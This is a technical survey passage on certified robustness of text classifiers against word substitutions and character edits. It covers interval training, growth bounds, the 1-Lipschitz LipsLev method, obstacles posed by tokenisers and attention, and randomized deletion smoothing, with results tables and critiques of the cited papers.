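Jia and colleagues compared this method with normal training and with data augmentation, which adds four copies of every training text with randomly substituted words. Besides IMDB, they used SNLI, where the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them.

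Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy under attack followed by certified accuracy. The bag-of-words networks average or sum the word vectors and ignore their order.

| Dataset | Network | Normal training | Data augmentation | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
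| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI | Attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

The abstract of Jia and colleagues' conference paper gives slightly higher accuracies under attack on IMDB, at 12% for normal training and 41% for augmentation, but the difference doesn't change the conclusions. Augmentation does much worse on IMDB than on SNLI, probably because four random samples cover almost none of the ways to alter a review of several hundred words.

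After interval training, the attacked and certified accuracies differ by at most 2.3 points, so a better verifier would raise certified accuracy only slightly. Standard accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag of words on SNLI. The interval-trained IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. That fits the finding for images that networks with narrow intervals can represent fewer functions.

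The genetic algorithm often fooled the normally trained network by changing many words, 15 in one example, but it either fooled the interval-trained network after changing a couple of words or failed. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

### A simplex for a limited number of edits

If the attacker can change only a few symbols, most of the volume of a box around the whole sentence covers sentences with too many changes. Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points. For one permitted substitution, the corners are the original sentence and every sentence that differs from it by one substitution. For up to δ substitutions, they moved each altered corner δ times as far from the original. The enlarged simplex contains every sentence with up to δ changes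 and has the same number of corners.

Each neuron in an affine layer reaches its lowest and highest values at corners of the input region, and a ReLU preserves the order of those values. The program can therefore pass each corner through the first layer and record every neuron's lowest and highest values. From the second layer on, it uses ordinary intervals.

For "this great film" with one permitted substitution, the corners are the original, "this fine film" and "this great movie". Their margins are 2, 1.5 and 2, so the lower bound is 1.5, which is exact. With two substitutions, the corner for "fine" is twice as far from "great", at (0, −1), and the bound drops to 1. This is below the true minimum of 1.5 because the simplex allows the same substitution to be made twice, but it is still much better than the box's bound of −0.5.

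Deeper networks lose some of this advantage. After the first layer, the intervals no longer record that only δ symbols can change in total, so the bounds for later layers must allow for changes at every position at once.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on short film-review sentences (SST) and news articles (AG News). Each character had one possible typo, a neighbouring key on the keyboard, and words could be replaced with synonyms from a database. Because text is discrete, they could test every permitted version of a short text and measure the true robust accuracy, which isn't feasible for images. The results in the table are for up to three changes on SST and two on AG News.

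| Test | Training | Standard | Under attack | Every version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, characters | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, characters | Interval | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, words | Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
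| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | Interval | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, characters | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, characters | Data augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| AG News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, characters | Interval | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST characters, adversarial training is almost as accurate as interval training under the HotFlip attack, but its accuracy falls from 74.9% under that attack to 25.8% under exhaustive testing. HotFlip missed simple changes such as "seen" to "sern", which turned one prediction from negative to positive. Adversarial training used the same attack, so this weakness affected training too. The interval-trained networks are the most robust here, unlike on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

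Interval training has only a small advantage over adversarial training when the perturbation set is small. With three word changes, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 permitted versions, and interval training led by 1.9 points. With three typos, the maximum was 1,436,026 versions, and the lead was 47 points. For the interval-trained network, Huang and colleagues report that interval bounds certified about as many sentences as exhaustive testing did, with only two passes per sentence.

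Embeddings that place synonyms closer together help certification even without interval training. When Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which do this, intervals could certify a normally trained network against one word change on up to 33.2% more examples.

### Growth bounds

Interval training is slow for LSTMs that read the text in both directions. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, timed it at almost five minutes per pass over IMDB, compared with 25 seconds for their own method. They penalise the network's sensitivity directly, using a growth bound matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the input domain. If each input j changes by dⱼ, then

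change in output i ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ |dⱼ|

The earlier classifier with margin 2a − b has entries 2 and 1, which give the same bound as its Lipschitz constant. The training loss is (1 − β) times cross-entropy plus β times the sum of all the entries.

On IMDB, a convolutional network trained this way had 90.2% standard accuracy and 76.3% to 84.3% accuracy under three attacks. Interval training gave 81.7% standard accuracy and about 76% under each attack. Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", but their results table lists it as accuracy under an attack called PSO, and their evaluation measures only standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. The matrix for an LSTM also covers only one reading step. Changing a word early in a review affects the output through every later step, so a certificate would have to combine the bounds for all those steps.

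Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. They bound every second derivative by an entry Tᵢⱼₖ, add the sum of these entries to the loss, and prove that

change in output i ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ |dⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ |dⱼ| |dₖ|

The formula is correct, but it can't give larger certificates than the 2025 version. The first sum already bounds the change, because M covers the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, so adding the second sum only makes the bound looser. For example, the function x² between 0 and 1 has a steepest slope of 2 and a second derivative of 2. Moving from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.25, while the first sum gives a bound of 1 and both together give 1.25. The second derivative would help if the first sum used the slope at the starting point. That slope is zero here, so the bound would be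 exactly 0.25.

The penalty might still make networks harder to attack, but the published comparison doesn't show this. Bouri and colleagues report up to 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a topic classification dataset, compared with 67.3% for growth bound matrices. Both figures are accuracies under attack, but they have different denominators. The 90.7% is a share of the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it can exceed the network's standard accuracy of 63.3%. As a share of all texts, it is about 57%, while the 67.3% was measured on randomly sampled texts. The same correction puts S-GBT below growth bound matrices in all twelve of the paper's comparisons between them.

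### Seven architectures and longer texts

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, measured actual certificates for seven types of network on IMDB. Three of them belong to or resemble the family of state-space models, which process text of any length with a memory of fixed size. For each word, they update every memory value h by

new h = a × old h + u

where a lies between 0 and 1. In Mamba, the best known of them, and in a simpler network called minGRU, the program computes a and u from the text. In S4D, a is fixed after training. The other four were an LSTM, a similar network called a GRU, a convolutional network and a bag of words.

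The networks were small, and the recurrent ones had two layers of width 64. Xie and Alanwar truncated the reviews to 512 words and allowed up to eight synonyms per word. They then put neutral text from software licences in front of each review and let the attacker replace words in that text too.

After normal training, standard accuracy was between 85.8% and 90.7%, but interval bounds certified no reviews for six of the networks and only 0.3% of reviews for the bag of words. The next table shows averages over three interval-trained networks of each type. The last column gives results in the limit where a neutral passage is repeated endlessly.

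| Network | Standard | Certified, review only | 1,024 extra words | 4,096 extra words | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 61.7% | 47.6% | 39.0% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| minGRU | 67.6% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 22.7% | 1.5% |
| S4D | 64.2% | 42.5% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 39.8% |
| Convolutional | 82.3% | 52.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% | 39.1% |
| Bag of words | 83.4% | 59.7% | 35.5% | 36.8% | – |
| LSTM | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
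| GRU | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

The GRU gives every review the same label, which is correct for 47.4% of the test reviews, so its certificates seem to be the most durable. The LSTM also gives every review the same label. Near-constant networks also distort some of the averages. One of the three S4D networks had a standard accuracy of 51.4%, barely better than guessing, but its certified accuracy in the limit was 48.7%, compared with 32.3% and 38.5% for the other two.

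Xie and Alanwar set five criteria before running this study, and the results failed four of them. For example, Mamba did not reach the target of 60% certified accuracy with at least 78% standard accuracy. Xie and Alanwar therefore present the figures as measurements, not as a successful training method. The convolutional network's 52.8% is well below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, but the training recipes differed, and Jia and colleagues used a language-model filter that made their test sets smaller.

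The certificates of Mamba and minGRU fall because training on reviews of at most 512 words can lower the interval loss by slowing the memory down, without making the final intervals any narrower. In both networks, u shrinks in proportion to 1 − a, so a memory value whose a is close to 1 changes very slowly. If a is 0.9999, the interval around that value reaches only 5% of its final width after 512 words, but 34% after 4,096. Training can't lower S4D's interval loss by slowing the memory down, because S4D's u doesn't shrink as a approaches 1.

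To test the explanation, Xie and Alanwar recalculated the bounds as if the intervals around the slow memory values had widened for only 1,024 words. This restored 92% of the certificates that Mamba had lost to wide intervals and 71% of those that minGRU had lost. Many other certificates disappeared because the neutral text itself changed the prediction, so no bound could restore them.

A second study increased the box size gradually, on a schedule modelled on that of Jia and colleagues, and results improved. It also added a loss term that covers any number of copies of the neutral passage, and a cap on how slowly the memory can change. With both additions, minGRU reached a standard accuracy of 83.7%, and its certificates covered every number of copies, including none, for 72.2% of the reviews. Two of the three Mamba networks trained this way fell below 78% standard accuracy. The cap also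 makes the networks lose earlier information. Once 4,096 neutral words had followed a review, their memory contained no detectable evidence of it.

### What blocks transformers

Interval bounds can handle a single attention step, and Jia and colleagues' attention network reached 72.4% certified accuracy on SNLI. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, stack many layers of attention, and large pretrained ones are harder to certify this way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a transformer whose base version has 12 layers, and got no usable certificates. The paper attributes this to intervals that grow exponentially with depth.

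Attention adds to the growth because interval arithmetic bounds each attention weight separately, without using the constraint that the weights sum to one. Suppose an attention step averages two words whose vectors both have the value 1 in the same coordinate, and their scores can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The true output in that coordinate is always 1, but each weight ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, so the computed interval runs from 0.54 to 1.46. The scores are also products of two uncertain vectors, which widens the intervals further, and the next layer takes these wider intervals as input.

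Training could in principle narrow these intervals, as it does in shallow networks. But people use BERT mainly for its pretrained weights, and ordinary pretraining doesn't keep intervals narrow. Forcing them to narrow would probably destroy much of what the network had learned.

Bounds tighter than intervals take much longer to compute. In tests on small two-layer LSTMs and GRUs, Xie and Alanwar changed one word 64 positions before the end of the text. Intervals certified nothing, while CROWN's linear bounds still gave useful radii for every review tested. Each bound took 160 to 181 seconds on four processor threads. That is far too slow for training, which needs a bound for every text at every step, whereas checking a finished network needs only one per text. Xie and Alanwar also cite transformer verifiers from 2020 and 2021 that handle inputs of a given length.

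Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack on 500 IMDB reviews for a classifier using BERT. However, they derive growth bound matrices only for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a relative of S4D, so their theorem doesn't cover BERT's transformer layers. Smoothing over synonyms avoids this problem because it doesn't need bounds on the layers.

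## A 1-Lipschitz text classifier for character edits

Interval training covers word replacements, but a typo can also add or drop a character, and one such edit can fool a large classifier. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give examples for a BERT model that sorts news into four topics. Changing "Elections" to "E2lections" in an item about Spain moved it from world news to science and technology, with 98.6% probability. Changing "TensorFlow" to "Te sorFlow" moved a software item to sports, with 99.7% probability.

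The LipsLev method trains a convolutional text classifier to have a Lipschitz constant of one when distance is measured in character edits. As with 1-Lipschitz image networks, a single forward pass gives the certified radius, which here is a whole number of edits.

### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The distance from "good" to "bad" is 3, because we can replace "g" with "b", replace one "o" with "a", and delete the other "o".

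Testing every text within a given distance quickly becomes infeasible as the distance grows. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a text of 200 characters has about 40,000 versions at distance 1, roughly half of them replacements and half insertions. At distance 2 it has about 800 million. If testing all the versions at distance 1 takes half a minute, testing those at distance 2 takes about a week.

Interval boxes also work poorly for these edits, because an insertion or deletion shifts every later character. If an attacker may delete any one character, the box at each position must contain both the original character and the next one. As with word substitutions, the bounds then cover texts with many changes at once.

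### A distance for hidden layers

Computing a Lipschitz constant for the whole network from those of its layers requires a distance between the sequences of vectors that pass from layer to layer. The Levenshtein distance doesn't suit these sequences because it counts two vectors as completely different even if they differ by 0.001. The Euclidean distance measures small differences but requires sequences of equal length, and inserting or deleting a character changes the length.

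LipsLev uses the edit distance with real penalty (ERP), which handles both. ERP aligns two sequences of vectors in order and may leave some vectors unmatched. Each matched pair adds the size of the difference between its two vectors, and each unmatched vector adds its own size. The ERP distance is the smallest total over all such alignments.

For example, the distance between the sequences (2, 5, 1) and (2, 4), where each vector is a single number, is 2. The alignment with the lowest total matches 2 with 2, which adds 0, matches 5 with 4, which adds 1, and leaves 1 unmatched, which adds 1.

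ERP equals the Levenshtein distance when each character is a one-hot vector and a vector's size is its largest absolute entry, because every insertion, deletion and replacement then counts as exactly 1. ERP can therefore measure distances both between input texts and between the sequences of vectors inside the network.

### The bound on the margin

The network turns characters into embeddings, passes them through one or more convolutions with ReLUs, adds up the resulting vectors over all positions, and computes the class scores from the sum. Each stage contributes one term to the bound:

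change in margin ≤ embedding term × convolution terms × output term × number of edits

The embedding term is the largest size of any single edit over the whole alphabet, measured using the character embeddings. The size of an insertion or deletion is the norm of the character's embedding, and the size of a replacement is the distance between the two characters' embeddings.

A convolution of width 3 applies to windows of three neighbouring vectors, with a separate weight matrix for each position in the window. Each vector therefore appears in three windows and is multiplied by a different matrix in each. The convolution term is the sum of the sizes of these matrices, where a matrix's size is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. The output term is the size of the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes being compared.

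Suppose the embedding term is 2, the three matrices of a single convolution have sizes 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the output term is 1.5. The product is 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, so each edit can lower the margin by at most 6. The radius is

certified radius = margin / product of the terms, rounded down

A text with a margin of 15 has a radius of 15/6 = 2.5, which certifies two edits. The margin must exceed the number of edits times the product, so a margin of exactly 12 certifies only one edit. With more than two classes, the program repeats the calculation for each rival class and takes the smallest radius.

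The convolution term fully accounts for replacements, but insertions and deletions are harder because they also separate neighbours that a filter used to combine, or bring new ones together. ERP distance does not always reflect this change. For example, the hidden sequences (1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) have an ERP distance of zero, since leaving a zero unmatched adds nothing to the distance. But a filter that adds each pair of neighbours turns them into (2) and (1, 1), which are 2 apart. Such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant under ERP, so multiplying ERP constants layer by layer is rigorous only for replacements. A rigorous certificate against insertions and deletions would also have to count the separated neighbours.

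### Training with a constant of one

Ordinary training does not keep this product small. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the effect on SST-2, which contains short film-review texts labelled positive or negative, and defined the size of a vector as its largest entry. Standard training gave 89.0% standard accuracy and a product of about 2,850. Certifying even one edit would have required a margin above that, and certified accuracy was 0%. A two-class network with a margin of 10 gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, so raising the margin into the thousands would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss.

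One remedy is to penalize the product in the loss. With a strong penalty, the network became almost constant. Its certified accuracy rose to 55.7%, but a constant classifier gets such certificates trivially.

LipsLev instead divides the output of every layer by that layer's term. Each rescaled layer then has a term of at most one, so the bound for the whole network is one and the certified radius is the margin rounded down. Training backpropagates through the division. Scaling up a layer's weights also scales up its divisor, so the network can increase its margins only by changing how its output depends on the text.

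On SST-2, this gave 62.8% standard accuracy and 7.3% certified accuracy at one edit. The standard accuracy is only about seven points above the nearly constant network's, and the certified accuracy is far below it. Still, the certificates are for a classifier that distinguishes between texts, although not well.

The accuracy is low partly because the terms are cruder than those of the orthogonal image networks. For a text convolution, the sizes of all the matrices in the window must add up to one. A filter that weights five neighbouring characters equally can give each at most a fifth, and its output is as large as its input only if all five contributions point the same way. Each further layer repeats this loss, so deeper networks would tend to produce smaller margins.

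### Results on AG-News

LipsLev does better on AG-News, a set of short news articles that Huang and colleagues also used. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks using three measures of vector size: the largest absolute entry (p = ∞), the sum of the absolute entries (p = 1), and the Euclidean length (p = 2). They attacked each network with Charmer, a search for damaging character edits, and tested every version of each text that is one edit away. They also ran Huang and colleagues' interval verifier.

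| Vector size | Standard accuracy | Edits | Under attack | Every version tested | Certified by intervals | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 65.23% | 1 | 47.90% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% |
| p = ∞ | 65.23% | 2 | 32.97% | Out of time | – | 11.60% |
| p = 1 | 69.63% | 1 | 54.47% | 54.43% | 18.93% | 34.50% |
| p = 1 | 69.63% | 2 | 37.77% | Out of time | – | 12.53% |
| p = 2 | 74.80% | 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% |
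| p = 2 | 74.80% | 2 | 46.47% | Out of time | – | 13.93% |

The Euclidean version had the highest accuracy on every measure. AG-News has four equally common classes, so a constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 25% at any number of edits. LipsLev's certified accuracy is above that level at one edit (38.80%) but below it at two (13.93%).

Exhaustive testing of the Euclidean network found that 12.7% of the texts are correctly classified but have an adversarial example one edit away. Another 23.3% are robust, but LipsLev can't prove it. The network therefore loses more certificates to the loose bound than to adversarial examples. At two edits, up to 32.5% of the texts could be robust but uncertified. The true figure is probably not much lower, since Charmer's results at one edit were within 0.13 points of the exact ones.

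On all three networks, LipsLev certified fewer texts than exhaustive testing found to be robust, which is consistent with its bound being correct. Individual certificates could still be wrong, and there are no exact figures for two edits.

LipsLev's main strength is speed. It took 0.0014 to 0.0097 seconds per text, while exhaustive testing at one edit took 15 to 29 seconds. This made LipsLev about 11,000 times as fast for two of the networks and 3,000 times as fast for the Euclidean one. The interval verifier took 17 to 32 seconds because it also has to process a large number of altered texts. It had no practical use here, since exhaustive testing was slightly faster and gave the exact answer.

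LipsLev beat intervals in a comparison of verifiers, not training methods. Both verifiers checked the same networks, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues had trained to suit LipsLev. Earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues show how much training matters. Their interval-trained AG-News network lost almost no accuracy to keyboard typos, although these form a much smaller perturbation set. These results don't show how an interval-trained network would do against arbitrary insertions and deletions. Training one would also be slow, because at 17 seconds per text, a single pass over the 120,000 training articles in AG-News would take more than three weeks.

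In the Euclidean version, the terms depend on the most that each matrix can lengthen a vector. Programs often estimate this with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. This problem doesn't arise for p = 1 and p = ∞, where the corresponding sizes are sums of absolute weights.

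### Short texts and lost accuracy

Short texts are hard to certify against character edits partly because texts with opposite meanings can be only a few edits apart. "A good film" and "a bad film" are three edits apart. If a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of one gets both right, their margins can add up to at most 3. Both can have a margin of 1.5, which certifies one edit each. No method can certify both at two edits, because some texts, such as "a bod film", are within two edits of both.

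LipsLev can usually certify longer texts against more edits. A news article about football tends to contain a team name, a score and several other words that reveal its topic, and changing all of them takes many edits. LipsLev adds up the evidence from all positions, while the most that one edit can change the total is the same for any text length. If every informative word adds 0.3 to the margin, a phrase with two such words has a margin of 0.6 and gets no certificate, while an article with ten has a margin of 3 and is certified against two edits.

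The constraint considerably reduces standard accuracy. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 26 points. On AG-News, the best LipsLev network misclassifies about a quarter of unaltered texts, compared with about a tenth for the normally trained character network of Huang and colleagues. The networks and test procedures differ, so the gap is only approximate, but users would notice a loss of this size even if nobody attacked the system.

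It isn't clear that this makes the classifier much more robust, as opposed to making its robustness provable. Huang and colleagues' normally trained network still classified 65.1% of AG-News articles correctly under the worst choice of up to two keyboard typos. The best LipsLev network classified 62.07% correctly under the worst single edit of any kind. The single-edit attack allows far more choices at each position, so LipsLev may well be more robust, but a fair comparison would need to test both networks against the same edits.

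### Tokenisers

LipsLev reads single characters, but most modern language models first split text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. This complicates the certificate because one character edit can change several tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates tokenisation with a small vocabulary that contains all the single letters and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". With this vocabulary, "revolution" is one token. Dropping the "i" gives "revoluton", which no longer contains "ution", so the best available split has seven tokens: "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "o" and "n".

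A network with a Lipschitz constant of one for token edits would thus need a margin above 7 to withstand this typo. Turning a token certificate into a character certificate requires knowing the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause, which is the tokeniser's own Lipschitz constant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this as an open problem.

*The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) makes some progress on it for byte-pair encoding, a common method that builds tokens by repeatedly merging adjacent pieces. It proves that one edit anywhere in a text can change the tokens by only a bounded amount if and only if the same is true of adding a symbol at the front. Whether a tokeniser has a finite Lipschitz constant therefore depends only on the effect of such additions. But the constant may still be large, and a classifier's margins would have to grow in proportion.

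Models can also be sensitive to how text is split into tokens, even when the text itself hasn't changed. Steger and colleagues found that splitting the same text into different valid tokens reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly split text kept its accuracy almost level. This data augmentation gives no certificate, but the result suggests that much of the sensitivity comes from always splitting text the same way in training.

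### Attention

Attention is a more serious obstacle, since it has no finite Lipschitz constant even when the number of words is fixed. The cause is its scores, which are products of two vectors that both depend on the input. The softmax, which turns the scores into weights, isn't to blame, since Luo and colleagues prove that its constant is only 1/2 under the Euclidean distance.

For example, suppose three words have the one-number embeddings 0, t and −t, and the score of each pair is the product of their embeddings. The first word scores zero with every word, so its output is the plain average, 0. If its embedding rises slightly above zero, the weight shifts from −t towards t, and the output changes by (2t² + 1)/3 times as much as the embedding. This factor is about 6 for t = 3 and about 600 for t = 30, and it grows without limit as t increases.

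A language model's vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings and the factor are bounded, but the resulting constant may be far too large to certify anything. Edits are also harder to handle in a transformer. Inserting a character into a convolutional network's input affects only the nearby windows, whereas every other word in a transformer's input can attend to an inserted word. If the new word receives a lot of attention weight, all the vectors in the sequence change, and the ERP distance adds up these changes.

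One alternative to the product is to score two vectors by their negative squared distance. This makes attention Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Another design, LipsFormer, replaces every transformer component with a Lipschitz version. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that no transformer had yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

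Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much such a constraint reduces performance. They trained 145-million-parameter transformers on internet text while limiting the size of every weight matrix. A network with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. When they loosened the limits enough to match the ordinary network's accuracy, the bound rose to 10^264.

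The bound of 10^264 is a poor guide to how the network behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary network, so the constrained network operates far from its worst case. But a certificate has to divide the margin by the bound, and dividing by 10^264 leaves a radius of practically zero. These bounds also apply to changes in vectors, so certifying edits would still require the extra step that ERP provides for convolutions.

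*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a design that avoids the dependence on length. For a fixed context of any length, the network is 1-Lipschitz in each word's vector. It treats the context as a distribution of vectors, and its output has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Replacing one word in a context of n words moves only 1/n of the probability, so each edit should affect the output less as the text grows. But if the vectors encode positions, an insertion changes the vector of every later word, and the total change no longer shrinks in the same way. The work is theoretical and doesn't certify a text classifier.

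Recent certificates for edits mostly avoid these obstacles. For example, *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths a classifier over randomly deleted tokens. This requires no bound on attention or any other layer, but it counts edits in tokens instead of characters.

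## Training on randomly deleted or replaced words

Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so smoothing a text classifier requires a different kind of noise from smoothing an image classifier. One option is to delete words at random. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced random deletion to detect malware, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text. The base classifier labels thousands of copies of a text, each with most of its words missing.

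### Why deletion also covers insertions and replacements

Smoothing can certify an input if nearby inputs produce similar noisy copies. Random deletion achieves this because texts that differ by a few edits often become identical after losing some words. Deleting the middle word turns both "this great film" and "this fine film" into "this film". If an attacker inserts "truly" before "great", deleting "truly" restores the original. The noise therefore doesn't need random insertions or replacements. Deletion also shortens the copies, so they take less time to classify.

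The proof uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of words outside this subsequence in the original and altered texts. Each word disappears independently with probability *p*, the deletion rate. Let *μ* be the top class's share of the votes on the original, and *q* its share on copies made from the common subsequence alone.

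Deletion removes all a extra words from the original with probability pᵃ. What remains is then a random piece of the common subsequence, and the top class gets a share q of those votes. In the worst case for the proof, it gets all the votes on the other copies, so

μ ≤ pᵃq + (1 − pᵃ)

In the altered text, deletion removes all b extra words with probability pᵇ, and the remaining pieces have the same distribution as before. The top class therefore gets at least pᵇq of the votes there. Solving the first inequality for q and substituting gives

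share after the attack ≥ pᵇ⁻ᵃ × (μ − 1 + pᵃ)

An insertion adds one to b, a deletion adds one to a, and a replacement adds one to both. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the top class keeps at least 98.1% of the votes after six deletions, 52.6% after six insertions and 52.1% after six replacements. Replacements are always the worst case, so a bound for r replacements covers any mix of r edits. That bound simplifies to μ − (1 − pʳ), where 1 − pʳ is the share of copies in which at least one replaced word remains.

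The prediction can't change while the top class has more than half the votes, so

certified radius = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down

At a rate of 0.9, this formula gives 6.39 for μ = 0.99, which certifies six edits, and 2.73 for μ = 0.75, which certifies two. CERT-ED's theorem also uses an upper bound μ′ on the runner-up's share, and puts 1 + (μ′ − μ)/2 inside the first logarithm. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, μ′ = 1 − μ and the two formulas agree. As with images, the program estimates these shares by sampling.

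The certificate is valid but not the largest possible, because it assumes that the classifier mislabels every copy in which an altered word survives. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gave the exact worst case for Gaussian noise, is too hard to apply here because many different deletions can produce the same copy.

### How many words to delete

Even a unanimous vote can't give a radius above log(1/2)/log p, so large certificates require high deletion rates. The next table shows how these rates affect RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, in the CERT-ED experiments. AG-News articles average 38 words, while IMDB reviews and the emails in SpamAssassin, a spam detection dataset, average about 230.

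| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | AG-News: accuracy | Median radius | IMDB: accuracy | Median radius | SpamAssassin: accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 94.84% | – | 93.47% | – | 98.02% | – |
| 50% | 0 | 94.76% | 0 | 94.34% | 0 | 98.19% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.33% | 2 | 89.60% | 1 | 97.81% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.72% | 3 | 88.26% | 2 | 97.81% | 6 |
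| 95% | 13 | 87.75% | 3 | 85.58% | 3 | 97.81% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.05% | 0 | 68.02% | 6 | 84.19% | 25 |

At a 50% deletion rate, certifying robustness to even one edit would require proving that the vote is unanimous over all possible copies, which no finite sample can do. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of a typical AG-News article are empty, and accuracy is no better than guessing among the four topics. Spam is much easier to recognise from fragments. At 95%, the classifier receives about 11 words of a typical email and is almost as accurate as without smoothing. Reviews are harder because the verdict may depend on a single word such as "not".

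Program files are long enough to allow even higher deletion rates. Huang and colleagues smoothed MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a file byte by byte, at a deletion rate of 99.5%. On a malware dataset called Sleipnir2, standard accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 byte edits. The median certified radius was 137, one below the maximum for that rate, so the votes on most files must have been almost unanimous. On a second dataset, VTFeed, even a lower rate of 99% cut standard accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

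A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but it can cover edits that would evade detection. When Huang and colleagues ran a set of industry detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so someone could evade most of those rules by editing that many bytes.

A word certificate also gives a character certificate, which allows a rough comparison with LipsLev. A single character edit usually changes one word, and at worst it splits or joins words, which counts as two word edits, so a radius of two words covers it. At a deletion rate of 80%, the smoothed classifier had a standard accuracy of 93.33% on AG-News, and at least half of the articles had a radius of two words or more. Its certified accuracy at one character edit is therefore at least 43%. The best LipsLev network reached 38.80%, with a standard accuracy of 74.80%. However,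 LipsLev's network is much smaller and needs only thousandths of a second per text, while deletion smoothing took about three seconds for an IMDB review because it classifies 5,000 copies.

### Training on shortened texts

An ordinary classifier is trained on few texts that are missing nine tenths of their words, so CERT-ED fine-tunes RoBERTa on such texts. Each training step deletes words from the training texts at the rate used for certification, joins the remaining words, and trains the network to predict the original label. The shorter texts also speed up training. A pass over IMDB took 128 seconds, compared with 258 seconds for the full reviews.

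It is unclear how much training on random deletions contributes to certified robustness. The main experiments on RS-Del, CERT-ED and AdaptDel don't include an ordinarily trained network certified under the same deletions. For RS-Del, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which smoothing did poorly with ordinary classifiers. For CERT-ED, they state that fine-tuning works better but give no figures. A large effect is plausible because image classifiers trained on clean images had almost no certified robustness, but those results used Gaussian noise, which is very different from deleting words.

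### Adapting the rate to the length

A fixed rate of 90% leaves five words of a 50-word review and 100 words of a 1,000-word one. The short review may lose the words that reveal its verdict, while the long one could probably lose many more. *AdaptDel* instead aims to keep a fixed number of words, k:

deletion rate = 1 − k/length, but never below a set minimum

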